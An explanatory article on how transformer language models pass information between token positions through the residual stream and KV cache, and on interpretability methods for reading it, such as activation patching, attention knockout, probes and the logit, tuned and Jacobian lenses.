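# How researchers read the information a language model passes between token positions

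## What a transformer passes from one position to the next

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It splits the text into tokens, each a word or a fragment of a word, and computes a stack of vectors, which are long lists of numbers, for every token. Researchers call any vector that a model computes while processing text an activation. When the model processes later tokens, it uses activations from earlier ones. These can contain information that the text doesn't state, such as the intermediate result of a sum or a rhyme that the model will use a line later. Interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, has produced several methods for turning activations into something a person can read. These methods all depend on the workings of the transformer, a network design from 2017 that nearly every current language model uses.

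### From token to residual stream

The blogger nostalgebraist uses the example text "Fido is a" in *information flow in transformers*. If each word counts as one token, the text has three positions, and the model computes a separate stack of vectors at each. The stack at position 3 starts with the embedding of "a", a vector the model learned for that vocabulary entry. This embedding is the same wherever "a" occurs, so on its own it gives no reason to expect "dog" next. That reason comes from the name "Fido", two positions earlier.

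The embedding then goes up through a series of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this as a running vector to which every layer makes two additions. An attention block adds information from the positions up to and including the current one, and a feed-forward block, a small network that works on one position in isolation, adds a result of its own. The running vector is the residual stream. Writing xᵢ for the residual stream at position i, one layer does this:

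xᵢ ← xᵢ + attention(x₁, x₂, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ ← xᵢ + feed-forward(xᵢ)

Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the final vector is the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers added. The unembedding, a large matrix, then turns this vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to one, and the software running the model draws the next token from the resulting probabilities.

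Information moves between token positions only through attention, because the feed-forward block processes each position separately. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) likewise describes attention as the only step in the architecture that mixes tokens.

### Heads, keys and values

An attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head has its own weight matrices, fixed once training ends, and uses them to compute three shorter vectors from the residual stream at each position:

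qᵢ = xᵢW_Q,  kⱼ = xⱼW_K,  vⱼ = xⱼW_V

It then combines them:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

outputᵢ = (Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ) W_O

Here i is the position that receives information, and j is a position that supplies it, either an earlier one or i itself. The vector qᵢ is the query at position i, and kⱼ and vⱼ are the key and value at position j. The dot product qᵢ · kⱼ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a large number when the vectors point in similar directions. The symbol d is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by its square root keeps training stable. The index m runs over all positions from 1 to i, so the attention weights aᵢⱼ for one receiving position sum to one. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, and the matrix W_O maps the sum back to the width of the residual stream.

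Suppose that at position 3 of "Fido is a" the scaled dot products of the query with the three keys are 2, 0 and 1. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The head's output is then mostly v₁, so it includes whatever v₁ encodes about the name.

The sums stop at i, so no position receives information from later ones. In *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) write this as a mask that sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, giving those positions a weight of zero. The equations above omit two steps that most current models include. These models rescale the residual vector before each block. They also rotate queries and keys, but not values, by an angle that depends on the position, so that word order affects how well a query and a key match.

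### Two routes forward

A position can influence later positions in two ways. The visible way is through the token, which the software samples, appends to the text and feeds back in as the next position's embedding. Sampling loses much of the information in the model's prediction. If the model gave "dog" a probability of 40% and "puppy" 35%, and the software drew "dog", the next position's embedding doesn't reflect that "puppy" was almost as likely.

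The other way a transformer passes information between positions is through keys and values. Every layer computes them at every position, and every later position reads them. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) describes the stored set as "write-once per token and read-forever". Keys and values pass information forward even while the model processes a user's prompt, when it samples no tokens.

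Some of what a position computes never reaches later positions. Tarasov and colleagues point out that a query is used only at its own step, because the newest output depends on only the newest query but on the keys and values of every position so far. The inner values of a feed-forward block are also lost, except for what the block adds to the residual stream. A single head's value vector is much narrower than the residual stream it is computed from, so it leaves out some of the information in the stream.

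Language models are trained to predict the next token, but they also compute information at a position that its own prediction doesn't need. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) investigates why. One of its toy tasks starts with a stretch of random tokens and continues with tokens drawn from those that most often followed "A" in that stretch. To solve it, a position in the random stretch has to register that the token before it was "A". This doesn't help the position predict its own next token, which is random, but later positions need it. When two-layer models were trained so that prediction errors at later positions could not adjust the keys and values at earlier ones, they could not learn the task. So ordinary training pushes a model to compute information at one position for use at another, an effect known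 as pre-caching.

Pre-caching accounts for only part of the surplus. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at one position tends to appear at others where it does nothing. Rofin and colleagues trained a model on transcripts of the board game Othello and looked at squares with no bearing on the next legal move. Weight sharing influenced how the model learned to represent these squares more (a 95% interval of 2.93 to 9.91 on their measure) than pre-caching did (0.55 to 3.05). This evidence comes from small models and one board game, but with any method of reading activations, finding information at a position does not show that the model stored it there for later use, or that anything later uses it.

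### Why information climbs the layers

Each layer's attention uses the residual stream as it stood when that layer began. Suppose layer 20 adds a result to the stream at position 5. The model has already computed layer 20's keys and values for that position, so the result can first appear in the keys and values of layer 21. Any later position, whether 6 or 600, can read it only in layer 21 or higher.

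If position 6 builds on the result, it can write its addition in layer 21 at the earliest, and position 7 can read that addition in layer 22. Each dependent step takes at least one layer, so in a model with 32 layers, a chain that starts at layer 20 can continue for at most twelve more steps. It ends there because no later attention layer can read what the last layer writes. The last layer's output affects the rest of the text only through the sampled token.

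That token is also the only way back down. It enters the next position at the bottom, with the full stack of layers above it. A model that writes out an intermediate result as text therefore gets all of its layers to work on that result again, at the price of squeezing it through a word. (Models that feed vectors back to themselves in place of tokens avoid the squeeze.)

nostalgebraist describes the resulting trade-off in terms of computing time. What a position can read from its predecessors in the early layers has had little processing, but plenty of layers remain to work on it. What it can read in the late layers has had a great deal of processing, and little room is left to do anything with it.

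During generation, the early layers at position 6 can't read the top layer's output at position 5, even though that output already exists. The constraint is there for training. If position 6 needed the top layer's output at position 5 before it could begin, the software would have to finish each position before starting the next. Under the constraint, it can compute layer 1 for the whole text at once, then layer 2, and so on, which makes training on long texts practical. Working layer by layer gives the same results as working position by position, so the weights a model learns in training also work when it generates word by word.

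Within these limits, information can take many paths. As it moves from the bottom of a 32-layer stack to the top, it can travel ten positions forward using jumps of any length in any of the layers. That gives about 1.1 billion distinct routes, not counting which head carries each jump. Some models block some of these routes. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that 29 of the 34 layers in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, use a sliding window, in which a position can attend only to recent positions. Information from far back has to come through the other five layers or be relayed through positions in between.

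### Is the cache only a shortcut?

To save time, software that runs a model keeps the keys and values of all earlier positions in memory, in the KV cache. According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), the attention work for one new token grows in proportion to the text's length with the cache, but with the square of the length if the model recomputes the earlier keys and values each time.

People disagree about whether this store is more than a shortcut. One side holds that nothing in it matters beyond the text. Qasim and colleagues write, "The cache is a speed optimisation and nothing more." They had six models, with 135 million to 4 billion parameters, generate 30 tokens with the cache, and then again while rerunning the whole text at every step. Always taking the most probable token, each model produced the same 30 tokens both ways, but took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long without the cache. The models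 are small by present standards, but the argument does not depend on size, because every step from the text to the keys and values is fixed arithmetic with fixed weights. It also holds for random sampling, because each sampled token is part of the text used for recomputation. Rounding can differ slightly if the hardware does the arithmetic in another order.

The other side holds that the model doesn't start from nothing at each word, because the cache carries forward the results of its earlier computation. According to nostalgebraist, this design gives a transformer "the benefits of recurrence" because it can store information at one position, read it at a later one, and store new results based on it.

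The weights and the full text completely determine the contents of the cache, so the cache adds no information beyond them. But the text does not state those contents, and working them out takes computation. Similarly, the question "What is 17 × 24?" determines the answer, 408, but someone who has only the question must multiply to get it. To rebuild the cache, the model runs its layers again at every earlier position, repeating whatever intermediate steps it took the first time. A model without a cache does this for each new token.

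Qasim and colleagues also argue that the cache is redundant because each layer's keys and values can be computed from the residual stream at that layer. This is correct, but the residual stream is not in the text either, so the same question applies to it.

The keys and values a model computes for a passage contain information about earlier text, which causes problems for engineers who reuse caches to save work. *DARIC* (2026) deals with systems that compute keys and values for a passage on its own and then insert them into different prompts. These stored vectors differ from the ones the model would compute if it processed the passage after the preceding text, and the difference limits the quality of the model's output. The difference grows with the number of separately computed passages in the prompt. The words in each passage are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely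 from whether the model had processed the preceding text.

The claim that the cache adds no information holds only if the full text is available. Some systems drop the oldest tokens of a long conversation but keep the keys and values already computed for the rest. As the online note *kv perturbation thread full* observes, the model computed those keys and values while the dropped tokens were still in the context. The cache can therefore hold information that can't be recovered from the remaining text.

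The redundancy is convenient for researchers because they don't have to save the activations while the model is running. If they have the weights and the complete transcript, including any hidden instructions at its start, they can recompute the activations later by running the transcript through the model.

### How much fits through each route

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, serves to compare the two routes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, 32 attention heads and 8 key-value heads for the 8B model. *LKV* (2026), a paper on shrinking the cache, confirms the layers and key-value heads for version 3.1 and gives 128 dimensions per head. There are fewer key-value heads than attention heads because groups of four attention heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Each position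 therefore makes available to later ones:

32 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 dimensions × 2 (a key and a value) = 65,536 numbers

At the usual 16 bits per number, the keys and values at one position take up 1,048,576 bits, or 0.13 megabytes, the figure Singh gives for Llama 3 8B. Identifying one token in the vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits (log₂ 128,256), so the keys and values take up roughly 62,000 times as much space as the token.

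That ratio measures storage, which is a poor guide to meaningful content. Because the text determines the cache, the vectors at position i can distinguish at most as many cases as there are possible texts of i tokens, which limits their information to 17 bits times i. At the tenth position, the million bits of storage hold at most 170 bits of information in this sense. The limit reaches the size of the storage only after about 62,000 tokens.

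Compression experiments support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Singh reports one method that stores keys and values at 3 bits per number with almost no loss in how well the model predicts text, and another that keeps about a quarter of the positions and nearly matches full accuracy on long-text benchmarks. Qasim and colleagues tested five methods that drop positions, including the second of these. With three quarters of the positions kept, the methods reproduced only 6 to 28% of the tokens generated with the full cache. Benchmarks count a right answer however the model reaches it, whereas an exact match counts every change of wording as an error, and one changed word alters what follows. The Qasim test also used only two small models and five prompts. Together, the results suggest that models can answer correctly without much of the stored information, but that their precise wording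 depends on far more of it.

Researchers can't tell from the ceiling or the compression results what the vectors are about. A 17-bit token can express a conclusion directly, while a megabit of keys and values may hold mostly information about grammar and word order. A plan or a suspicion might take up a tiny part of it. To learn what the model passed forward, researchers have to decode the vectors. The developer decides separately whether to show that information to the user.

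## Choosing which positions, layers and heads to read

For a conversation of 10,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B computes 320,000 residual vectors, one per layer at each position, plus 2.56 million keys and as many values. Researchers can decode only a small part of this, so they first look for the activations that affect the behaviour they want to explain. They mostly use two techniques, both of which intervene on the model while it runs. Activation patching locates information by replacing an activation. To trace where information moves, researchers use attention knockout, which cuts the connection between two positions.

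### Swapping one activation

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with two prompts that differ in one fact. A model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". To find where the model represents the landmark, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt (the clean run) and save its activations.
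2. Run it on the Louvre prompt (the altered run) and record the output.
3. Run the Louvre prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the residual stream at "Louvre" after layer 10, with the activation saved from the same place in the clean run.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards "Rome".
5. Repeat for other layers and positions.

The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the score that the unembedding gives a token, and the difference here is the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris". Suppose it is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the altered run and 2.5 after the swap:

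recovered = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2.5 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0) = 75%

This one activation carries enough of the difference between the two landmarks to restore three quarters of the effect.

Repeating the swap at every layer and position produces a grid of percentages. If the landmark is a single token, swapping its embedding always recovers 100%, because that turns the altered prompt into the clean one. Swapping the last layer's output at the final position also recovers 100%, because the unembedding computes the prediction directly from that vector. The rest of the grid shows how the information gets from the landmark's embedding to the last layer's output at the final position.

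*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information was somewhere else. That is only safe if a single activation can change the answer. If the answer needs information from two positions together, restoring either one alone does nothing, so the test misses both. A researcher can find them by reversing the swap and putting altered activations into the clean run, where altering either position breaks the answer. If either position is enough by itself, the reversed test misses both and the original test finds them. Heimersheim and Nanda call the original direction denoising, which tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and the reverse noising, which tests whether it is necessary.

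Researchers prefer logits to probabilities because the model's components add to the residual stream, so their effects on the logits roughly add up too. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can also mislead, because a swap that merely damages the altered run makes the model less confident of "Paris". This raises the difference even though the swap brought in no information about Rome. Researchers can detect this by checking the two logits separately.

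The altered prompt determines what a researcher can find. Swapping between "The Colosseum is in" and its Italian translation shows where the model represents the language. Changing the end of the Colosseum prompt from "in the city of" to "in the country of" shows where the model represents whether the answer should be a city or a country. Neither comparison reveals a component that works the same way in both prompts, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

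### Blocking the route between two positions

Attention is the only way information moves between positions inside the model, so researchers can test a route by blocking it. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout, which sets the attention score between two chosen positions to minus infinity in every head of a layer. The model ordinarily hides later positions with the same mask. The other weights grow so that the total is still 1. In the "Fido is a" example, where one head at position 3 gave the three words weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, blocking "Fido" changes them to 0, 0.27 and 0.73.

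Geva and colleagues used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct completion is "Apple". They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), each on about 1,200 prompts that the model answered correctly. Because information blocked in one layer can arrive in the next, they blocked attention in several layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the other words cut the probability by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. So the last position first receives what the prompt asks about the subject, then information about the subject itself. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the test with prompts in English and other languages, and found that both kinds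 of information reached the last position in layers 10 to 20.

A knockout tests only direct connections. If an intermediate position already holds information about the subject, the last position can still get it from there. A knockout also disturbs the head in other ways, as the reweighting in the "Fido" example shows, so a drop in performance may not come from the missing information. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) uses control tests for this reason. Its prompts list options that each have a marker, a name and a description. One test blocks the markers from attending to the names, and the controls block other kinds of connection in the same layers.

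Attention weights from a normal run are easy to inspect, but they are an unreliable guide to which positions matter. A weight shows how much of a value vector a head takes, not what the vector contains. By layer 20, the value vector at a comma may mostly contain information that the comma's position gathered from a name ten words back. A high weight also doesn't show that the information is relevant to the answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) studied prompts about facts such as which sport an athlete plays, and found heads that extract a particular kind of fact about the subject whether or not the prompt calls for it. Such a head attends strongly to the athlete's name even when the question is about something else.

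### Information that is present but unused

Many studies rely on probes instead of interventions. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from an activation. If it succeeds, the activation contains the fact, but the model may not use it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used both probes and interventions on the same activations and got different results.

Ma and Rui had models complete rhyming couplets. After a first line such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," the second line has to end in a word like "night". They trained probes to predict this rhyme word from the activations at the newline between the two lines, which is the last token before the model starts writing. The rhyme word comes eight tokens later on average. Probes trained to predict eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies in ordinary text, but did far better in couplets.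 In the largest models of three families (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3), the newline probes also clearly outperformed probes at the positions just after the newline.

Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the newline with one from a run whose first line ended differently, for instance in "fear". In Gemma-3-27B, a swap at layer 33 made 63% of the second lines rhyme with the new word. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same swap had almost no effect at any layer. Replacing the newline's activations in all layers at once changed the rhyme in only 1 to 2% of cases in these two models, compared with 67% in Gemma. Swapping the activation at the rhyme word itself did work in the Qwen and Llama models. Their later positions apparently get the rhyme from that word, and the newline holds a copy that has little or no effect.

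One alternative explanation is that later positions combine both sources, so that changing only the newline is not enough. But in those two models, changing only the rhyme word's position redirected the rhyme in every layer, including late ones, by which point the newline should already have held the original rhyme. The result rests on five pairs of prompts and one kind of verse. Ma and Rui also acknowledge that their swaps leave a question open about Gemma: the newline might influence the rhyme only when someone inserts a foreign activation there. (Anthropic researchers had earlier found evidence of a planned rhyme at the newline in Claude 3.5 Haiku.)

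### Results that mislead

Testing components one at a time can miss heads that have an effect only in combination. When Ma and Rui swapped the output of each attention head separately at Gemma's newline, no head had a measurable effect. Three heads there gave 95 to 99% of their attention to the rhyme word, but swapping all three together also had almost no effect. Swapping those three and the next two in the ranking redirected 46% of rhymes. A stricter test changed only what each of the five heads had picked up from the rhyme word. It redirected 57% of rhymes, which was 90% of the effect of replacing the whole residual stream. Random sets of heads had no effect.

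Information can also be spread across positions, because a name may take up several tokens and the model may have copied it to other positions. Researchers therefore often start by swapping the activations at a group of neighbouring positions, then narrow the search.

When researchers disable an important head, a backup head that normally contributes little may replace part of its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference would appear to add only 0.6.

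Some interventions put the model in a state that no text would produce. Early patching studies altered the prompt by adding random noise to its embeddings. The results depended heavily on the amount of noise, and with slightly less the model could still recover the right answer. Prompts made of ordinary words avoid the need to choose a noise level, but swapping activations between them still combines activations from two texts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) measured how far three common interventions moved activations from those the model computes by itself. All three moved them further than natural variation would, even though the model gave the answers the researchers expected.

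Patching part of an activation can produce the right answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which this happened, though researchers disagree about how common it is. The paper also notes that estimates from patching become less clean as the clean and altered activations get further apart, because the effects of separate components start to interact. Both problems are good reasons to keep the two prompts similar.

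### Why a position holds information for later ones

One possible reason is pre-caching, in which the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) contrasts this with a second explanation, breadcrumbs, in which what the model computes for the current prediction also turns out to help later ones.

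In the sentence "The product of 17 and 24, as anyone can check, is 408", the model can predict the comma after "24" without multiplying. If it multiplies at "24" anyway, it is pre-caching the product for later use. In "She flew to Paris for a week and walked along the Seine", recognising at "Paris" that this is a city and a destination helps the model predict "for" and, later, "Seine". Information that helps with both the next token and a later one is called a breadcrumb.

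Pre-caching is possible because of how training adjusts the weights. Write ℓⱼ for the prediction error at position j, and θᵢ for the weights as the model applies them at position i. (The weights are the same everywhere, and the index only keeps track of where the model uses them.) Training follows the sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The gradient terms with j = i train the computation at position i to improve the prediction made there, while the terms with j > i train it to help predictions at later positions. Wu and colleagues trained models without the second group, which they call myopic training. The myopia gap is the difference in prediction error between myopic and ordinary training. A large gap means good performance depends on pre-caching, or computing features specifically for later positions, and a small gap means breadcrumbs, the features already computed for the current prediction, are nearly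 enough.

They first built a task that nearly requires pre-caching. Each position receives a random number x. With probability p it has to return the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding positions, and otherwise it returns its own x. Computing sin(10x) at a position never helps with that position's own answer, but without it a later position has to compute ten sines at once. Two-layer models with ordinary training had errors between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on p. Myopic models had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, hardly better than always answering zero, which scores 1.26. Probes also found sin(10x) in the ordinary models after the first layer, even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of the values are not needed at any later position.

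The result was different for ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture, with 124 million parameters, on short passages of web text. The error (cross-entropy, where lower is better) was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. When they zeroed all keys and values from earlier positions, it rose to 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of attending to earlier positions. To measure how much preparing for later tokens worsens the current prediction, they also tested a model that received its past activations from the ordinary model and had only the next token to predict. Its error was 3.26, just 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's.

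The gap widened with size in Pythia, a family of open models that Wu and colleagues tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models had already gone through ordinary training before the myopic phase, so the comparison is less clean than the one with GPT-2. They are also tiny by current standards. If the trend continues, current models pre-cache considerably more, but no one has tested this by training a frontier model myopically.

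Rofin and colleagues found a much bigger gap, 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 without, when they trained very small models on simple children's stories. Both the texts and the models differ from those of Wu and colleagues, so it is unclear which explains the bigger gap. Probes for grammar, such as a word's part of speech, worked about equally well with and without myopic training, which suggests that simple syntax does not depend on pre-caching. Information about how far into the story a passage came depended at least partly on pre-caching.

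To study a larger model that they could not retrain, Rofin and colleagues removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. A feature is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept. For a feature at position i, they measured the change dⱼ in the model's prediction of each later token j, and computed

Q = (Σⱼ>ᵢ₊₁ dⱼ) / dᵢ₊₁

A high Q means that the feature mainly affects tokens after the next one. Features related to code and other formal text were especially common at both extremes of Q. The team also found that predicting words several tokens ahead from an activation relied more on features that serve the immediate next token than on high-Q features. So when a probe predicts a future word, a breadcrumb is the likelier explanation, and the prediction alone is weak evidence of a plan.

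### Measuring how far ahead models plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a representation as a plan only if it causes the model to produce a specific later word or concept and also shapes the words in between so that this word fits. For example, a model planning to write "accountant" should first write "an", not "a". In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, this ability grew with size. In couplets, the models often settled on a rhyme before they reached it, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. This fits Ma and Rui's finding that no Qwen3 model used the rhyme information at the newline, since a model can settle on a rhyme partway through the second line.

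Other measurements find more information about text the model has yet to write, but do not test whether the model uses it. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trained probes to predict attributes of a whole response, such as its structure or which character a story will feature. Within a model family, the probes worked better on bigger models. For some attributes, accuracy was high near the start of a response, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. *ParaScopes* (2025) looks for information about longer stretches of upcoming text.

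Another weakness of probes is that a flexible one can learn to work out the answer itself. In *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compress groups of activations into a small set of codes instead of training a classifier on the answer. They then calculate the mutual information between codes from different parts of the text, meaning how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. They applied this to small models on three kinds of data. When the task was to find a path through a network of points, activations from before the answer shared information with steps well beyond the next one. On an artificial grammar with mostly local rules, the shared information was concentrated near the next token. The models also retained information about correct answers that they did not give. The method averages over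 many texts, so it can't show what a model was planning in a particular conversation. Two sets of activations can also share information because both depend on the same earlier words, without one causing the other.

### Where to look first

Researchers looking for information about a stretch of text often start at its end, since a position can attend only to itself and what came before. In a subject's name, only the last token can draw on all the others. When Geva and colleagues converted that token's activation in the upper layers into a ranked list of vocabulary words, close to half of the top 50 were related to the subject. Punctuation, newlines and the special tokens that mark the end of a turn in a conversation are good candidates for the same reason. The embedding of a newline is also identical at every newline, so anything specific that a researcher decodes there must have come from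 earlier text. The end of the user's turn is particularly useful because the model has processed the full request but has not started its reply.

Some of these tokens carry little information. In Gemma-3-27B, the newline strongly affected the rhyme, but the comma directly before it had almost no effect. Qwen3 and Llama-3 encode the comma and newline as a single token, so researchers have to check how each model splits text before comparing positions across models.

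The layer matters as much as the position, because an activation starts as the embedding of the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) located this change by finding the vocabulary token closest to the residual stream at each layer. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the stream mostly matched the current token in layers 0 to 6 and the predicted token in layers 21 to 26. In between, the nearest tokens were often meaningless fragments. Averaged over 1,000 passages, the predicted token became the better match at around layer 17. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar transition at different depths.

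The layer at which a position switches from matching its own token to matching a prediction also varies within a text. In a passage containing "musical chord into", the position of "chord" switched to the prediction "into" at layer 18. The position of "musical" still matched "musical" at layer 20, then switched to "instrument", a plausible but incorrect prediction. Reading both positions at layer 19 would therefore give the input token for "musical" and the predicted next token for "chord".

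The middle layers produce meaningless fragments because their activations don't resemble individual vocabulary entries, but the swaps show that those layers hold plenty of information. In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, the newline had its strongest effect on the rhyme at layer 33, just past the halfway point. Middle layers are also a sensible place to look for information passed to later positions, because enough layers remain above them to use it. Late layers are better for finding out what the model is about to write.

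Each swap takes another run of the model, which limits how many swaps researchers can test. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the whole residual stream and then moving to individual heads. The last step is path patching, which tests whether two components are directly connected by letting a swapped activation affect only one chosen component. In the 10,000-token conversation, testing 300 punctuation marks and turn boundaries at every fourth layer takes 2,400 runs, compared with 320,000 for every position and layer. Attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each swap without running it, can help screen the remaining positions and layers.

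## Reading a vector as a ranked list of words

After choosing a position and a layer, a researcher has a vector of several thousand unlabeled numbers. The quickest way to interpret it is to apply the unembedding, the matrix that scores the vocabulary at the end of the model. A lens applies this matrix to a vector from an earlier layer and sorts the vocabulary by score. Researchers usually look at the top ten or twenty-five entries. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens differ in what they do to the vector before unembedding it.

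### The logit lens

The logit lens leaves the vector alone. Write h for the residual stream at one position after some layer, W_U for the unembedding, and norm for the rescaling that the model applies just before it unembeds:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

In a toy model, the residual stream has three numbers and the vocabulary has three tokens, "cat", "dog" and "fish", one on each axis. W_U is then the identity matrix, so if we skip the rescaling, the scores equal the numbers in the vector. For h = (2, 0, 1), the scores are 2 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and 1 for "fish". Softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so "cat" ranks first in the lens's output.

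The method assumes that the direction that represents "cat" in an earlier layer is the same one that raises the score of "cat" at the output. This is roughly true in the last few layers, because the vector there is already close to the final one. It is less true in earlier layers, which is why Lys and colleagues found meaningless fragments in the middle layers.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens tries to correct the mismatch with a separate map for each layer, consisting of a matrix A and a vector b:

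tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

Researchers train A and b so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities as closely as possible. The trained lens then uses a middle layer's vector to predict what the model will output at that position.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit and tuned lenses both concern the next token, but a position can also hold information that matters only for later tokens. *Future Lens* (2023) was an early attempt to predict tokens several steps ahead from an activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which ranks tokens by how much a vector, on average, makes the model more likely to produce them, either immediately or later in the text.

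A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. The entry in row 2, column 1 gives the change in the second number of an output for a tiny increase in the first number of an input. Here the input is the residual stream at position t after a given layer, and the output is the final layer's residual stream at position t′, which is either t itself or a later position. The lens averages these tables:

J = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

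J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

Suppose J swaps the first two coordinates in the toy model. Raising the first number in the middle layer then raises the second number in the final layer, which determines the score for "dog". For h = (2, 0, 1), Jh is (0, 2, 1), so the J-lens ranks "dog" first, with probability 0.67, whereas the logit lens ranked "cat" first. If J left every vector unchanged, the two lenses would agree.

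When t′ is later than t, the effect travels through attention, so J includes the average effect a position has on later ones through its keys and values. Gurnee and colleagues also built a version that holds the attention weights fixed, so a change reaches later positions only through the values, and this version performed about as well.

A Jacobian from one text would mix the model's general tendency to say "dog" when a vector contains that concept with effects specific to that text. The averaging separates them. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, similar to the data used in the first stage of training. Each text requires one backward pass (the computation that finds gradients in training) for each number in the residual stream. The result is one matrix per layer, and each reading then takes only a matrix multiplication and the unembedding. In Claude Sonnet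 4.5, the model used for most of their results, ten texts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses at finding intermediate steps.

Anthropic doesn't publish how many layers its models have. Gurnee and colleagues number them from 0 to 100, so "layer 38" means 38% of the way up.

### The case against the tuned lens

On one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before it could give the answer, "red". The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively higher layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it gave fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 upwards, with "Mars" lower on the list. Its training rewards predicting the model's output from early layers, which pushes intermediate steps out of the top ranks.

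Gurnee and colleagues then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the model to work out a known concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens found that concept most reliably on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and word associations, and larger for the other four sets, which included couplets and arithmetic. The tuned lens came last, and for associations and couplets it found almost none of the concepts. In those two sets the next token was a full stop or a newline, so even a perfect prediction of it would not reveal the concept.

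The J-lens directions also mattered more to the model's computation. Gurnee and colleagues erased each lens's direction for the intermediate concept in the two-step questions, and erasing the J-lens direction changed the output probabilities about twice as much as erasing either of the others.

Their last criticism is that in the lower third of the layers, the trained matrix A does almost nothing. The tuned lens forecasts better than the logit lens there nearly entirely because of b, which is the same for every input. In the toy model, leaving h unchanged and adding b = (0, 0, 3) gives scores of 2, 0 and 4, so the lens gives "fish" a probability of 0.87. Adding the same b would also put "fish" first for many other vectors, whatever they contained.

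Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains the difference between a trained map and a Jacobian in an outside review that Anthropic commissioned, collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). A trained map shows what the final layer usually contains when a middle layer contains "basketball", including everything the layers in between tend to derive from basketball. A Jacobian measures the effect of adding a tiny amount of "basketball", too little to set off those further steps, so the reading stays closer to what the vector already contains.

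These tests measure what the J-lens's inventors want from a lens. The tuned lens is the best of the three at predicting the model's next token at every layer, as its training would suggest, and the J-lens is the worst through most of the model. Researchers still have a reason to use the tuned lens if they want to know how early an answer becomes predictable. The logit lens needs no preparation, and Gurnee and colleagues found that it captures much of the same content as the J-lens in the upper layers.

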